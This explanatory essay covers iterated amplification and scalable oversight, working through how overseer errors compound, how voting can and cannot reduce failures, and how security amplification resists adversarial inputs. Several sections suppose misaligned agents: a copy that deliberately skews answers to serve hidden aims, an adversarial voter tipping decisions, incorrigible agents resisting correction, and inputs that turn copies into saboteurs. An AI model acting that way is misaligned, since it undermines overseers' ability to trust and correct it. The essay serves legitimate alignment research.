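# Can a fallible human, helped by copies of a model, reliably oversee the agents trained to imitate them?

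## How a person helped by copies of a model sets the training targets

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI system to do work that no person can do, or even judge, unaided. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described it at OpenAI in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives those to several copies of the system being trained. The system then learns from the person's final answer, and the improved system helps with the next, harder question. Researchers class this as a scalable oversight method, one of several that aim to let people supervise work they could not judge alone.

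The overseer is whoever supplies the answers or scores the system trains on. Here, that is a fallible person helped by fallible models, and their mistakes go into the next model's training data.

### Tasks that nobody can grade

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. For some tasks a short program can supply one, by counting the score in a game of Go or checking that a list of numbers is in order. For others people supply it, by labelling images or rating how well a car drove. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training signal for tasks they call "beyond human scale". One person cannot do such a task, or follow enough of it to judge another's attempt. Their examples include economic policy and the design of a public transit system, which they work out in more detail.

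Suppose a city wants to know which of two transit designs is better. A developer could train a model to imitate people's verdicts, but those may be very far from optimal. The developer could instead collect records of how transit systems fared over the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. The remaining option is to train on a proxy, something that is easy to measure now and tends to go along with what the city wants, such as riders' reported satisfaction. A model that optimises reported satisfaction hard enough may end up manipulating people into giving high ratings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

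### One round of amplification

Iterated amplification builds the missing training signal from smaller judgements that people can make. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the method, lists two requirements. A person must be able to identify the smaller parts of a given piece of the task, and must be able to do very small instances directly, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

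Write H for the person and X for the agent, the model in training. H and several copies of X together form the amplified overseer, written Amplify(X). A round goes like this:

1. H receives a question Q: which of the two transit designs is better?
2. H asks a sub-question that would help, say which design costs less in total. A copy of X answers it.
3. H reads the answer and asks another. Which design would be more useful to the city? What could go wrong with each? After a fixed number of sub-questions H stops.
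4. H weighs the sub-answers and writes a final answer A.
5. The developers train X to produce A when it receives Q, in one go and without help.

The last step, distillation, turns a slow composite of person and models into a single fast model. It uses only the question and the final answer, so X never has to reproduce the sub-questions. Christiano and colleagues expect that X might solve the task in a totally different way, with heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. They see this flexibility as a strength, since solving the pieces separately is often much less efficient. But it also means that someone who inspects H's sensible-looking list of sub-questions learns little about how X reaches its answers.

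At first X answers at random, so H can answer only what H could have answered alone. X learns those easy answers. H can then use X for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. H splits questions only one level deep in each round, but the depth builds up over the rounds. The copy that compares total costs has already trained on answers that H put together from estimates of construction and maintenance.

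H's time is scarce, so the 2018 design includes a second model, H', which learns to stand in for the person. Four processes run side by side. H answers some questions with X's help, and the system records every decision H makes. H' trains on those records, learning to predict which sub-question H would ask next and what H would conclude. H' and X together answer further questions. X trains on the results. H' has to learn only how to split and combine, which should take much less data than learning the whole task, but its training can never stop, because X's answers keep changing and H' must predict how H would respond to the new ones. So the targets on which X trains come from a model's guess at what the person would have done. (In the paper's own experiments a hand-written program played the part of H.)

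If every imitation were perfect and the splitting could go on for ever, the result would be HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on. A reader commenting on Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), worked out how quickly the imitated group grows. If the first model is useless and the person always consults two copies, the model after n rounds imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 after ten rounds.

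Nobody can build HCH, but it is useful because it describes what the training aims at and removes the errors of imitation, leaving only the person's own. If H tends to underrate maintenance costs, so does every copy of H in the tree, and the idealised answer still differs from the ground truth (the correct answer).

### Three places where a mistake can enter

H can leave out a sub-question that matters. If H asks what each transit design costs to build but not what it costs to maintain, the comparison can be wrong even when every copy of X answers correctly. The same can happen in OpenAI's example of defending a computer network, where a person breaks the problem into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The person could easily leave out the interaction.

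One of the transit sub-questions calls for measuring current ridership, correcting for flaws in the measurement and extrapolating. If a copy of X skips the correction, it may give H an inflated forecast. H may well not notice, because the method is meant to let H work from small parts of a long design document without absorbing all of it. X is also likely to do badly on sub-questions unlike any in its training, so the developers have to choose a pool of training questions broad enough to cover whatever H asks.

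Even with sound forecasts and cost estimates, H can combine them badly, for example by giving too little weight to expenses thirty years off. Weighing the answers is partly a value judgement, on which there may be no fact to get wrong, but it also takes reasoning, where H can make mistakes. If "serves more people" and "earns more in fares" both rest on one ridership forecast, they are not two independent points in a design's favour. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of mistake as a separate failure when AI agents do safety research. Each piece of evidence can be right within its stated uncertainty, yet the overall verdict can be badly overconfident because somebody misjudged how the uncertainties are correlated.

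Over several rounds, H's mistakes in combining sub-answers turn into mistakes in the sub-answers themselves. If H weighs the costs badly and writes a wrong A, X learns it. Later, when H faces a bigger question, perhaps how the city should spend its whole transport budget, a copy of X gives that same wrong A as a sub-answer, with nothing to show where the mistake came from. H' adds further errors in choosing sub-questions and combining sub-answers whenever it mispredicts H.

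### The key assumption

Christiano and colleagues state the assumption on which the method rests: a person can direct several copies of X so that together they "perform better than a single copy". Let a(·) stand for the share of questions that a system answers correctly. One way to write the assumption is then

a(Amplify(X)) > a(X).

Beyond that, they require only that the collaboration helps at all, even if it is very inefficient. Ten agents that together do 10% better than one would be enough. They also argue that coordinating copies is in some ways easier than running a team of people, since the copies can work one after another and nobody has to manage incentives or office politics. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite those handicaps.

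This seems plausible for many tasks, but it only requires the overseer to do better than the agent, and both can still be far from the truth. Suppose X gets 40% of questions right and Amplify(X) gets 44%. That is the 10% improvement, so the assumption holds, but more than half of the training targets are wrong. Further rounds need not fix this. If the gain halves each time, accuracy goes from 44% to 46% to 47% and never passes 48%, although the assumption holds at every step. These figures also assume that X copies the overseer perfectly. In practice distillation loses some accuracy, so the agent improves only if amplification adds more than distillation loses.

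Answers can also improve on average while one kind gets worse. Amplify(X) might forecast ridership better than X does but estimate maintenance costs less accurately, and X would then learn the worse cost estimates along with the better forecasts.

Nobody can directly measure whether Amplify(X) beats X on the tasks the method is meant for. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no external measure of a good answer, and that what counts as good is implicit in how H decides to combine the sub-answers. Without ground truth from another source, the evidence that Amplify(X) is better is largely H's own impression.

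### Getting it right and meaning well

A city might call an adviser reliable because the adviser's answers are correct, or because the adviser would never work against the city. Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) distinguishes these properties and defines an AI as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly thinks the operator prefers them to oranges has made a mistake but is still aligned. So is one that overlooks a harmful side effect out of ignorance. More knowledge would make either assistant better at its job, but not more aligned.

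In the transit case, a copy of X might give H an inflated forecast by mistake, because it failed to correct the ridership data. A copy might also inflate the forecast deliberately, acting against H, because training left it with an aim of its own that the larger design would serve. Both can produce the same number, so H cannot tell from the number which has happened.

Cotra lists three conditions for the scheme to work, and they are closer to the second sense of reliable. Distillation and amplification must each preserve alignment, and at least some people must be capable enough that, given unlimited time and memory and assistants about as clever as themselves, they could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could. This third condition is far stronger than doing better than one copy. She thinks the conditions are necessary but probably not sufficient, and none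 of them limits how often H errs on the way. Good intentions in the agents would not correct the targets either. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research agents with no hidden aims could still produce catastrophically misleading safety assessments, because human judgement of such work is systematically flawed.

### Random, systematic and correlated errors

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) models the person as a function from a question to a probability distribution over answers, because someone asked the same question twice may answer it differently. Random errors would often disappear if the person were asked again, while systematic errors recur nearly every time the person answers a certain kind of question. Drawing more answers to the same question therefore filters out random errors, but getting around a systematic error requires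 asking different questions.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a person's errors are random or systematic. Someone who is wrong 10% of the time may have a 10% chance of error on every question, or may always get the same 10% of questions wrong and the rest right. If those questions are all about maintenance costs, asking about maintenance again won't correct the errors. The figure also depends on which questions are asked. The institute points out that people who do well on the questions they normally meet could do much worse on the strange ones that a trained oversight procedure ends up giving them.

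Judges' errors are correlated when they tend to go wrong on the same questions. Two judges who each err independently on one question in ten will both be wrong on one in a hundred. If they err on exactly the same questions, both will be wrong on one in ten, and the second judge will catch none of the first's errors. Copies of X share their weights and training data, which Bowkis and colleagues give as a reason AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones. H is not an independent check on the copies either, because X learned from H.

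### Copying the overseer or pleasing it

Christiano and colleagues trained X by imitation in their experiments, but they suspect that developers would use ratings instead in many important applications. The developers would learn a reward function from Amplify(X) to predict how this amplified overseer would rate an answer, then train X to maximise the predicted rating.

The overseer's mistakes have a different effect when an agent is trained on scores rather than by imitation. Suppose the amplified overseer is too easily impressed by detailed ridership tables. An agent that imitates the overseer will include such tables about as often as the overseer does. An agent trained on scores tries many kinds of report, and because those with tables score higher, it gradually learns to include tables everywhere, whether or not they are accurate. Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure,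 and expect the remaining errors to be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Random errors, by contrast, do more harm when the agent imitates the overseer than when it is trained on the overseer's scores. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the overseer gives a badly wrong one 1% of the time, the average score of a terrible answer changes by at most 0.01, so the agent still has good reason to avoid it. An agent that faithfully imitates an overseer with the same 1% error rate will give the terrible answer one time in a hundred, and the next round of training builds on those errors.

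Cotra places imitation among the lower-risk techniques available, though it limits the agent to what its overseer can already do. Repeated amplification should raise that limit. One reader of her post calls the imitation version safe and the scoring version unsafe. Another wonders whether an overseer who only provides answers to imitate is overseeing anything. The claim that imitation is safe assumes that X will keep matching the amplified overseer on questions outside its training set. Agreement during training does not show that it will, since X may reach its answers differently than H does.

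## How random errors add up, and whether voting removes them

An overseer who makes ten decisions to reach an answer, each with an independent 1% chance of error, has a 9.6% chance of making at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Iterated amplification chains far more than ten decisions. In 2016 Christiano pointed out that naively combining agents to make them more capable also makes them less reliable, and that after several repetitions even a tiny chance of failure could approach certainty. As a remedy, he proposed reliability amplification, which combines several runs of an agent so that the combination fails less often than a single run.

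### From one question to 121

Suppose H splits every question into three sub-questions, and each sub-question gets three of its own. Trees of increasing depth then contain 1, 4, 13, 40 and 121 questions. Let e be the chance of a fresh error on any one question, whether in splitting it, answering it or combining the sub-answers. If errors are independent and any error is fatal, a tree of N questions fails with probability

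1 − (1 − e)ᴺ.

With e = 1%, the five trees fail 1%, 3.9%, 12.2%, 33% and 70% of the time.

Nobody has to run a whole tree at once for this to happen, because each level corresponds to a round of training. The first agent answers with a 1% failure rate. H consults three copies of it, adds a 1% chance of a slip, and produces training targets that fail 3.9% of the time. If the next agent learns to fail at that rate, H's new targets fail 12.2% of the time. After four rounds the agent answers in one go, with nothing to show how many steps its answer rests on, and is wrong 70% of the time. (Training might average some random errors out instead of copying them, which is a matter for experiment.)

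The 33% figure also assumes that errors are independent. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), which models a chain of five tax decisions, notes that true accuracy can differ from the product of the step accuracies in either direction. It is higher when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and lower when they are spread out or arise as one worker hands over to another. In the tree of 40, the share of wrong final answers can range from 1%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of trees, to 40%, if no two errors fall in the same tree. The 33% figure is much closer to the worst case than to the best.

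### When a wrong sub-answer does no harm

The assumption that any error is fatal is too harsh for many ordinary mistakes. If one transit design costs twice as much as the other, a maintenance estimate that is 5% too low won't change the verdict. H may also notice an implausible figure and ask again. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) observes that a later agent in a chain can mask an earlier error, pass it on or turn it into a different one.

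Let r be the chance that a wrong sub-answer makes the answer above it wrong. If sub-answers fail at rate f, the answer above them fails at rate

1 − (1 − e)(1 − r·f)³.

Setting r = 1 gives the figures above. With r = 1/3, the same five trees fail 1%, 2.0%, 3.0%, 3.9% and 4.8% of the time, so each level adds about one percentage point. With r = 1/10, the failure rate levels off at about 1.4% as the tree gets deeper. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on whether r is above or below one divided by the number of sub-questions. Below that value, errors disappear on the way up the tree faster than splitting multiplies them.

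An honest mistake in a cost estimate may well have a low r. An agent working against H would pick errors that change the verdict and that H won't notice, so its r could be close to 1. Christiano's proposal is mainly about this danger, for which the harsh assumption is a reasonable starting point.

### Three agents and an approval vote

Christiano describes an unreliable agent as a random draw. With probability 1 − e the draw gives a benign agent, one that is benign on every input. With probability e it gives an adversarial one. The aim is to build, from several draws, a composite of similar ability that behaves adversarially much less often than e. For a single decision the procedure is:

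1. Draw three agents.
2. Let them talk for a while.
3. Each agent proposes an action.
4. Each agent votes for every proposal it approves of, which may be more than one.
5. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and chance breaks any tie.

If all three agents are benign, the action is fine. If two or three are adversarial, the procedure fails. Exactly two are adversarial with probability 3e²(1 − e), and all three with probability e³, which together make

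3e² − 2e³.

At e = 1%, this comes to 0.03%, or about one failure in 3,400. Taking such a vote on every question, including H's own splitting and combining, cuts the failure rate from 33% to 1.2% for the tree of 40 and from 70% to 3.5% for the tree of 121.

These figures assume that two benign agents always defeat a single adversarial one. Let q be the chance that the bad proposal wins instead. The failure rate per question is then 3e(1 − e)²q + 3e² − 2e³. Picking one of the three proposals at random makes q equal to 1/3, which brings the failure rate back to about 1%. If the benign agents let the bad proposal through one time in ten, the rate is 0.32%, and the tree of 40 fails 12% of the time, ten times as often as with perfect recognition. If the adversarial agent is persuasive enough to win half the time, the rate per question is 1.5%, which is worse than asking one agent.

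Christiano hopes that benign agents can recognise good proposals at least somewhat better than chance, since repeating the procedure could then build up a large gain. The mathematics in *Odds Law* (2026) supports this, but the repeated checks can also reject many good answers. Each independent check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by the probability of accepting a right answer divided by the probability of accepting a wrong one. If a check accepts 60% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, the odds go up by a factor of 1.2. When an answer has to pass every check, getting from a 1% error rate to 0.1% takes 13 checks, and a good answer passes all 13 about once in 770 attempts.

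### Where to hold the vote

Suppose the developers run the whole 40-question tree three times and vote only on the final answers. This takes 120 answers, the same as asking three agents at every question. Each tree fails 33% of the time, and by the formula 3e² − 2e³, voting lowers the failure rate only to 26%. With 121-question trees, voting raises the failure rate from 70% to 79%.

Voting makes the result worse in the larger tree because each voter is wrong more often than right. More generally, *Odds Law* states that for questions with two possible answers, adding voters makes the majority almost certainly wrong if each voter is right less than half the time. If each voter is right exactly half the time, no way of combining the votes helps. With many possible answers, the right one can still win with less than half the votes, provided the wrong votes are spread across different answers.

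Running three copies only at the top of the tree, on the same sub-answers, would help even less. In the tree of 40, it would lower the failure rate from 33.1% to 32.4%. As Tunctürk and colleagues point out, replicating the final agent can't mask an error that every replica receives from the same earlier stage.

Distillation makes a better arrangement affordable. In each round, H can put every sub-question to three copies of the fast agent and use the majority answer, so that an error has to occur in two separate runs to reach H. If the agent fails at rate f and H still slips 1% of the time, the new targets fail at rate

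1 − 0.99(1 − 3f² + 2f³)³.

With repetition, the failure rate settles at about 1.1% rather than reaching 70%, and nearly all of it comes from H's own slips in the latest round. The rate settles only if H's slip rate is below a threshold between 3% and 4%. At 3%, the failure rate settles just below 6%, but at 4% it reaches 8% after four rounds, 45% after ten and 82% after eleven. The calculation also assumes that the agent's errors vary from run to run. If the agent has learned an error as its usual answer to a question, three copies will agree on it.

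Larger trees need more votes per question, but not many more. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that keeping each step's error below δ/L is enough to keep the overall failure rate below δ over L steps. For a 1% failure rate over 40 questions, the limit is 0.025% per question, which a three-way vote with a 0.03% error rate just misses. A step also fails if none of the proposals is good. Drawing more proposals makes that less likely, but somebody still has to choose between them.

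Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, keep drawing answers until one leads every rival by k votes. If each draw is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With an error rate of 0.1% per draw and a task of about a million steps, requiring a lead of two votes leaves a 65% chance of an error somewhere, and requiring three cuts it to about 0.1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A theorem in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) has the same logarithmic dependence on the number of steps, for chains in which no later step can repair an error. The number of votes it requires also grows with the inverse square of the right answer's margin over the most likely wrong one, so halving the margin quadruples the votes.

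Meyerson and colleagues tested their scheme on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and a small language model made all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks without an error. This is good evidence that the arithmetic holds for a long chain of exactly checkable steps. The theory is less complete for a tree of delegated questions. The Condorcet jury theorem, the classic result on majority voting, covers independent voters answering a single question. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists extending the theorem to pipelines, debate and hierarchical delegation as an open problem.

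### Failures that all copies share

Now suppose that half of the 1% failure rate comes from errors that all copies make together. On any question there is then a 0.5% chance that every copy fails, perhaps because they all misread the same ambiguous figure. Voting can't remove these shared failures. Even if it removed all the others, the tree of 40 would still fail with probability 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or 18%.

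| Questions in the tree | One agent per question | Three-way vote, independent failures | Three-way vote, half the failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 13 | 12.2% | 0.4% | 6.4% |
| 40 | 33% | 1.2% | 18% |
| 121 | 70% | 3.5% | 46% |

The split between shared and independent failures follows the model that Tunctürk and colleagues use. They note that when all failures are shared, the group can never be more reliable than its strongest member. Adding voters doesn't reduce shared failures, so using five voters instead of three would cut independent failures from 0.03% to about 0.001% per question but hardly change the last column.

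Whatever combines the votes can also fail. Tunctürk and colleagues give it its own failure rate, which adding agents cannot reduce. If it fails once in a thousand questions, the tree of 40 fails 5% of the time instead of 1.2%, even with fully independent agents. In amplification, H may combine the votes, or the model H' that stands in for H may do it.

Repeating a check has a similar limit. According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), taking the majority verdict over independent runs of a check makes the verdict more dependable but doesn't change which cases the check tends to accept. If a check usually passes forecasts that skip the correction for flawed ridership data, a majority vote will pass them even more often. One critic of iterated amplification makes a related argument that, in later rounds, voting keeps each new agent close to the typical behaviour of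 the current copies, so if that behaviour has already drifted from what the person wanted, voting preserves the drift.

### What the voters must be able to do

Ordinary fault-tolerant computing runs a calculation three times and takes the majority result. Christiano gives three reasons why reliability amplification is harder.

Runs that do a calculation correctly all get the same result, but many of H's questions have a wide range of good answers. Suppose an agent picks at random from 100 answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. Three runs will almost always give three different answers. Unless the agents can recognise one another's good answers and agree on one, voting can't filter out the bad answer, and the failure rate can't fall below 1%. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this difficulty because every position in their version of the puzzle had one correct next move, so they could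 count exact matches. Agents could count matching answers to "Which design costs less?", but for "What could go wrong with each?" they would have to discuss and judge the proposals.

The agents also need roughly balanced abilities. Christiano's extreme case is a small chance of drawing a malicious superintelligence and a large chance of drawing a friendly human. Two humans deliberating with a superintelligence would probably end up doing what it wanted. An adversary cleverer than the other agents can tip the vote between the two benign proposals towards one with a flaw too subtle for the others to see, even if its own proposal loses. The chance that at least one of three agents is adversarial is about 3e, so an adversary has almost three times as many opportunities to influence the outcome as it would if H consulted one agent.

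Honest agents of unequal ability cause a milder version of the problem, because weak agents can outvote a strong one. When Tunctürk and colleagues had three language models extract chemical hazard statements, voting protected against the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. The test covered only nine substances, so that last comparison is inconclusive.

Voting takes more work than running three agents instead of one, because each agent also has to read the other proposals, criticise them and argue. If the agents have a fixed amount of time, this leaves less of it for the question, and Christiano was not sure that anything could make up for the loss. An agent that could have worked out the ridership correction in the full time may have to skip it, and the other two may skip it as well because they are under the same pressure. The vote would then have turned a rare individual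 slip into a shared one.

### Plans that run over several steps

H usually makes a sequence of decisions, since each sub-question depends on the earlier answers. Voting before each step may not help, because the agents can be following different plans. Suppose three agents are forecasting ridership: one plans to build the forecast up neighbourhood by neighbourhood, another to compare similar cities, and the third to extend past trends. All three plans are sound, but each agent's opening sub-question makes sense only as part of its own plan. Once the vote has picked an opening, only the agent that proposed it knows how to continue. If that agent fails at a later step, the other two can't take over, so the group is no more reliable than one agent.

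Christiano answers that the agents must agree on the plan as well as on the step. The three need to develop a joint version of whatever private notes or intentions one agent would have formed, so that any of them could continue from it. It would also be enough for two agents to share a plan, as long as the third could arbitrate if those two later disagreed.

He did not show that agents can do this. The million-step result doesn't show it either, because Meyerson and colleagues gave every agent the strategy for solving the puzzle and the current position of the disks. They did this to separate carrying out a plan from finding one. In iterated amplification, finding the plan is a large part of H's job, because H decides how to split the question.

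### Weighing capability against reliability

Splitting a question makes the composite more capable but less reliable. Voting improves reliability, but the time it takes reduces capability. A developer who alternates the two could end up with a composite that is better on both measures or worse on both.

Say that a round of capability amplification raises capability by Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while a round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R and lowers capability by Δ. Christiano's condition for coming out ahead is

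Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

The left side is the capability gained for each unit of reliability given up, and the right side is the capability lost in regaining that unit. The logarithms are there because the factors multiply over successive rounds.

Suppose a round of splitting combines the work of four agents, which multiplies a small failure rate by about 4. At e = 1%, a perfect three-way vote divides the failure rate by 34. Since log 34 is about 2.5 times log 4, one vote offsets about two and a half rounds of splitting, and the condition holds as long as the vote reduces capability by less than 2.5 times what a round adds. If the bad proposal gets through one time in ten, the vote divides the failure rate by only 3.1, so the condition holds only if the vote reduces capability by less than about 0.8 times what a round adds. If half the failures are shared, the first vote halves the failure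 rate and a second vote barely lowers it further, so the condition soon fails however much capability a round adds.

In the best case, where voting takes a failure rate of e to about 3e², Christiano thought success almost guaranteed for small enough e. Suppose three rounds of splitting add more capability than one vote removes. Each round multiplies the failure rate by 4, so a vote followed by three rounds takes e to about 192e². This lowers the failure rate only if it starts below 1/192, or about 0.5%. An agent that starts at 0.4% finishes at 0.31%, more capable and more reliable than before, while one that starts at 1% finishes at 1.9% and becomes less reliable with each further cycle.

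Christiano expected the realistic case to be less favourable, with each vote dividing the failure rate by a constant. He thought the condition plausible but by no means certain. The person's reliability and how faithfully the learning procedure copies also limit how low the failure rate can go. He wrote that if voting doesn't work well, cascading failures could make any attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones fail.

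### Why scores may tolerate a noisy overseer

All this applies mainly to agents trained by imitation. When an agent is instead trained on scores from 0 to 1, an overseer's rare random failures barely change an answer's average score. Christiano describes this as a form of reliability amplification already built into training on scores.

But the scores that matter come from the amplified overseer, whose failures add up too. Suppose they come from a 40-question tree without voting, so that 33% of them can be arbitrarily wrong. In the worst case, a terrible answer that deserves 0 averages 0.33, while an excellent one that deserves 1 averages 0.67. The excellent answer still wins, though the agent needs more samples to learn this. With 121 questions and 70% of scores wrong, the terrible answer could average 0.70 and the excellent one 0.30, and training would favour the terrible one. So training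 on scores can tolerate a much higher rate of random failure than imitation can, but in the worst case only if that rate stays below one half.

The protection is also weaker for answers of similar quality, because even a 1% failure rate can reverse the order of two answers whose true scores differ by less than about 0.01. It works only against random failures, since systematic ones do not average out.

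Christiano adds that training on scores is never perfect, so the trained agent still has some chance of making a bad decision even when the scores are good. Combining many such agents in the next round multiplies that chance, so voting may be necessary after all.

### Where the failure probability comes from

A reader of Christiano's proposal wondered how an agent could have the same small chance of failing on every question. If the agent nearly always fails on some questions, voting makes failure on them more likely. The reader suggested that the proposal makes more sense if failure means that the agent becomes incorrigible, that is, stops accepting correction from the people in charge. Whether that happens could depend on the agent's motives rather than on the question.

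The reader then found a problem with this reading too, since it doesn't explain why there would be no inputs that almost always make the agent incorrigible. Perhaps the first agent sees only inputs so small that it is always corrigible, and amplification preserves that. But then the agent would never be incorrigible, and there would be no failure probability for a vote to reduce.

Someone else asked whether the method depends on independent results, since combining three identical agents gains nothing. Christiano agreed. He defines a benign agent as one that is benign on all inputs, and he treats inputs that make every copy fail as a separate problem called security amplification.

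Whether voting removes random errors depends on where the randomness comes from. A language model picks its words partly at random, so one run may contain a mistake that two other runs of the same model don't. Voting works well against such mistakes, and extra copies cost little to run. But if the randomness is in training, which occasionally produces a model with bad aims, every copy of that model has the same aims, and voting among the copies doesn't help. Developers would have to train three models separately, which costs more, and the three may still make the same mistakes if they all learn from the same overseer's answers.

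## Questions on which the person is predictably wrong

Voting cannot remove failures that come from the input. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a clever argument that would convince a copy of him to sabotage the work he is doing with the other copies. If ten copies read the argument, all ten become saboteurs. He calls this an attack. Security amplification, which he proposed in 2016, means combining runs of an agent so that inputs with this effect become harder to find.

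### How an agent inherits the person's weak points

Suppose H believes any ridership forecast that comes with a narrow margin of error, however careless the work behind it. X learns from H's answers, so it learns to accept the careless forecasts too. Better training doesn't help, because a more accurate imitation of H accepts the bad forecasts more consistently. If X trains on H's scores instead, narrow margins may spread to every forecast, as the ridership tables did.

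Christiano's examples of bad inputs include tricks, threats and bugs in the interface people use to give their judgements. He expected many such inputs, because complicated computer systems usually have many vulnerabilities, on both the human and machine sides.

Bad inputs can also arise without an attacker. One reader of a paper on HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves, worried less about strings of nonsense that hypnotise their reader, which would soon get garbled on their way through the tree, than about patterns of thought that repair themselves. If a message strays slightly from such a pattern, human nature pulls the next person's reply back towards it, and an ordinary enthusiasm or grievance might grow stronger each time someone passes it on.

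### Measuring security by the difficulty of an attack

A developer could measure security by the share of inputs that are bad, but Christiano thought it more meaningful to ask how hard a bad input is to find. The two measures can give very different results. Suppose an agent knows 20,000 words and fails on one three-word phrase. Only one three-word string in 8 trillion is bad, but if the agent behaves a little more oddly with each correct word, an attacker can find the words one at a time in at most 60,000 tries. An agent that trains on an overseer's scores gets this kind of feedback on its attempts, so it can come across the overseer's weak points in a similar way.

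Christiano wanted each round of security amplification to multiply the number of tries needed to find a bad input. If that number starts at a million and each round multiplies it by a hundred, three rounds raise it to a trillion. After each round, the developers would distil the result into a fast agent, which need not be more capable than the one before. If this worked, a weak but well-meaning agent could score the results of a very large search without the search simply finding whatever the agent wrongly approves of.

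The method removes only weaknesses that came from the person. Distillation introduces others, such as a neural network's unpredictable behavior on inputs unlike its training data. Christiano left those to separate methods, so the final agent is at best as secure as the learning process that produced it.

### Showing each worker a small piece

Christiano hoped to get this extra security from meta-execution, in which many copies of the agent work on a question and none of them sees all of it. A worker handling a 300-page transit report might receive only the message "the document with list of chapters [x]", where [x] points to other workers who can answer questions about the chapters. The reasoning is also divided, with each worker doing a small part. Whoever wrote the report therefore controls only some of what a worker reads. The rest depends on how other workers chose to represent the report,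 so an attacker has to get a harmful message past those choices.

Christiano tried the idea on three kinds of weakness, though he claimed only that it was plausible. In the simplest case, an agent fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about the weakness, so nobody can filter out the phrase. Under meta-execution, a worker receives "the sentence with list of words [x]", and a different worker handles each word. The workers work out that the sentence denies that someone is doing something, and they store the activity separately. The system can use the sentence without any worker reading the three words together.

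In a harder version, the agent fails if it even thinks of the phrase. The workers then have to vary their wording at random, so that an attacker can't count on any unusual phrase coming up. If this cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 5%, the agent now fails only by chance, and an ideal three-way vote would reduce the rate to about 0.7%. The defence doesn't work for common phrases such as "one more", which the agent will keep coming across. Christiano thought an agent that fails on such a phrase was too insecure to start from.

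An unreasonably compelling argument persuades people without giving them good grounds. Workers can't guard against one by hiding words from one another, because somebody has to evaluate the argument. Christiano hoped that workers could do so more abstractly, by deciding how to check whether one kind of conclusion follows from one kind of premise, instead of reading the step and asking whether it feels right. He judges an evaluation by whether a person who fully understood how it went would still think they should have been persuaded. If a lobbyist wins H over by flattery, H would probably change their mind on reading "I agreed after he praised my judgement."

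But some bad arguments might pass this test. H finds the argument convincing, looks at an outline of how it convinced them, and approves. H then reviews that review and approves again, and so on without end. Christiano calls this a fixed point, and it would limit security amplification. If an attacker can find such an argument in a billion tries, no number of rounds of amplification can make an attack take more tries than that.

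He struggled to think of a plainly wrong argument that would survive every review, and suggested that an argument which does survive may be convincing for reasons the person endorses. This makes the person's considered judgement the standard, but considered judgement can also be systematically wrong. If H thinks a narrow margin of error is a sign of careful work, H will accept a bad forecast that has one, approve of having accepted it, and approve of that approval. The forecast is still wrong, which matters when the overseer's answers become training targets.

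The third weakness is a broken intuition. Someone may answer a question in twenty seconds without being able to explain how, so nobody can split the judgement further. Most of these quick answers may be sound while a few are very unreliable. Christiano's example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes a person panic and answer irrationally. An attacker could build an argument that relies on the unreliable ones. Since nobody can inspect the intuition, Christiano proposed changing the argument around it. For instance, H might ask about several similar cases and check whether the answers are consistent. That would expose an erratic intuition, but not one that is wrong in the same way every time.

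### Why small pieces are not enough

Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it was now clear to him that meta-execution can't work on its own.

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He gave $3,000 to Eric Langlois, who pointed out that meta-execution is Turing complete, meaning that workers with the right instructions could carry out any computation a computer can. For example, one message could hold a simulated machine's memory and another its current position, while the workers update both step by step. If an attacker can slip such instructions into the input, each worker may handle its own piece sensibly while the system runs the attacker's program.

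Langlois accepted that a particular group of workers might not be vulnerable to this kind of attack, but he suspected that any group able to answer general questions would be. A precedent in computer security is return-oriented programming, where an attacker strings together fragments of code already in the program, without adding any. William Saunders added that splitting work into small pieces may make such attacks harder to notice, because no worker sees enough to recognise what the whole system is doing.

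### What a person cannot do six words at a time

The longest message that Christiano thought certain to be safe was about six common English words. Workers limited to such messages are what he called an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common queries. The advantage of a fixed list is that researchers could study in advance how the overseer should handle each kind of query, instead of relying on what one person thinks of in fifteen minutes. They couldn't check every entry, because a billion queries at a minute each would take about 8,000 working years.

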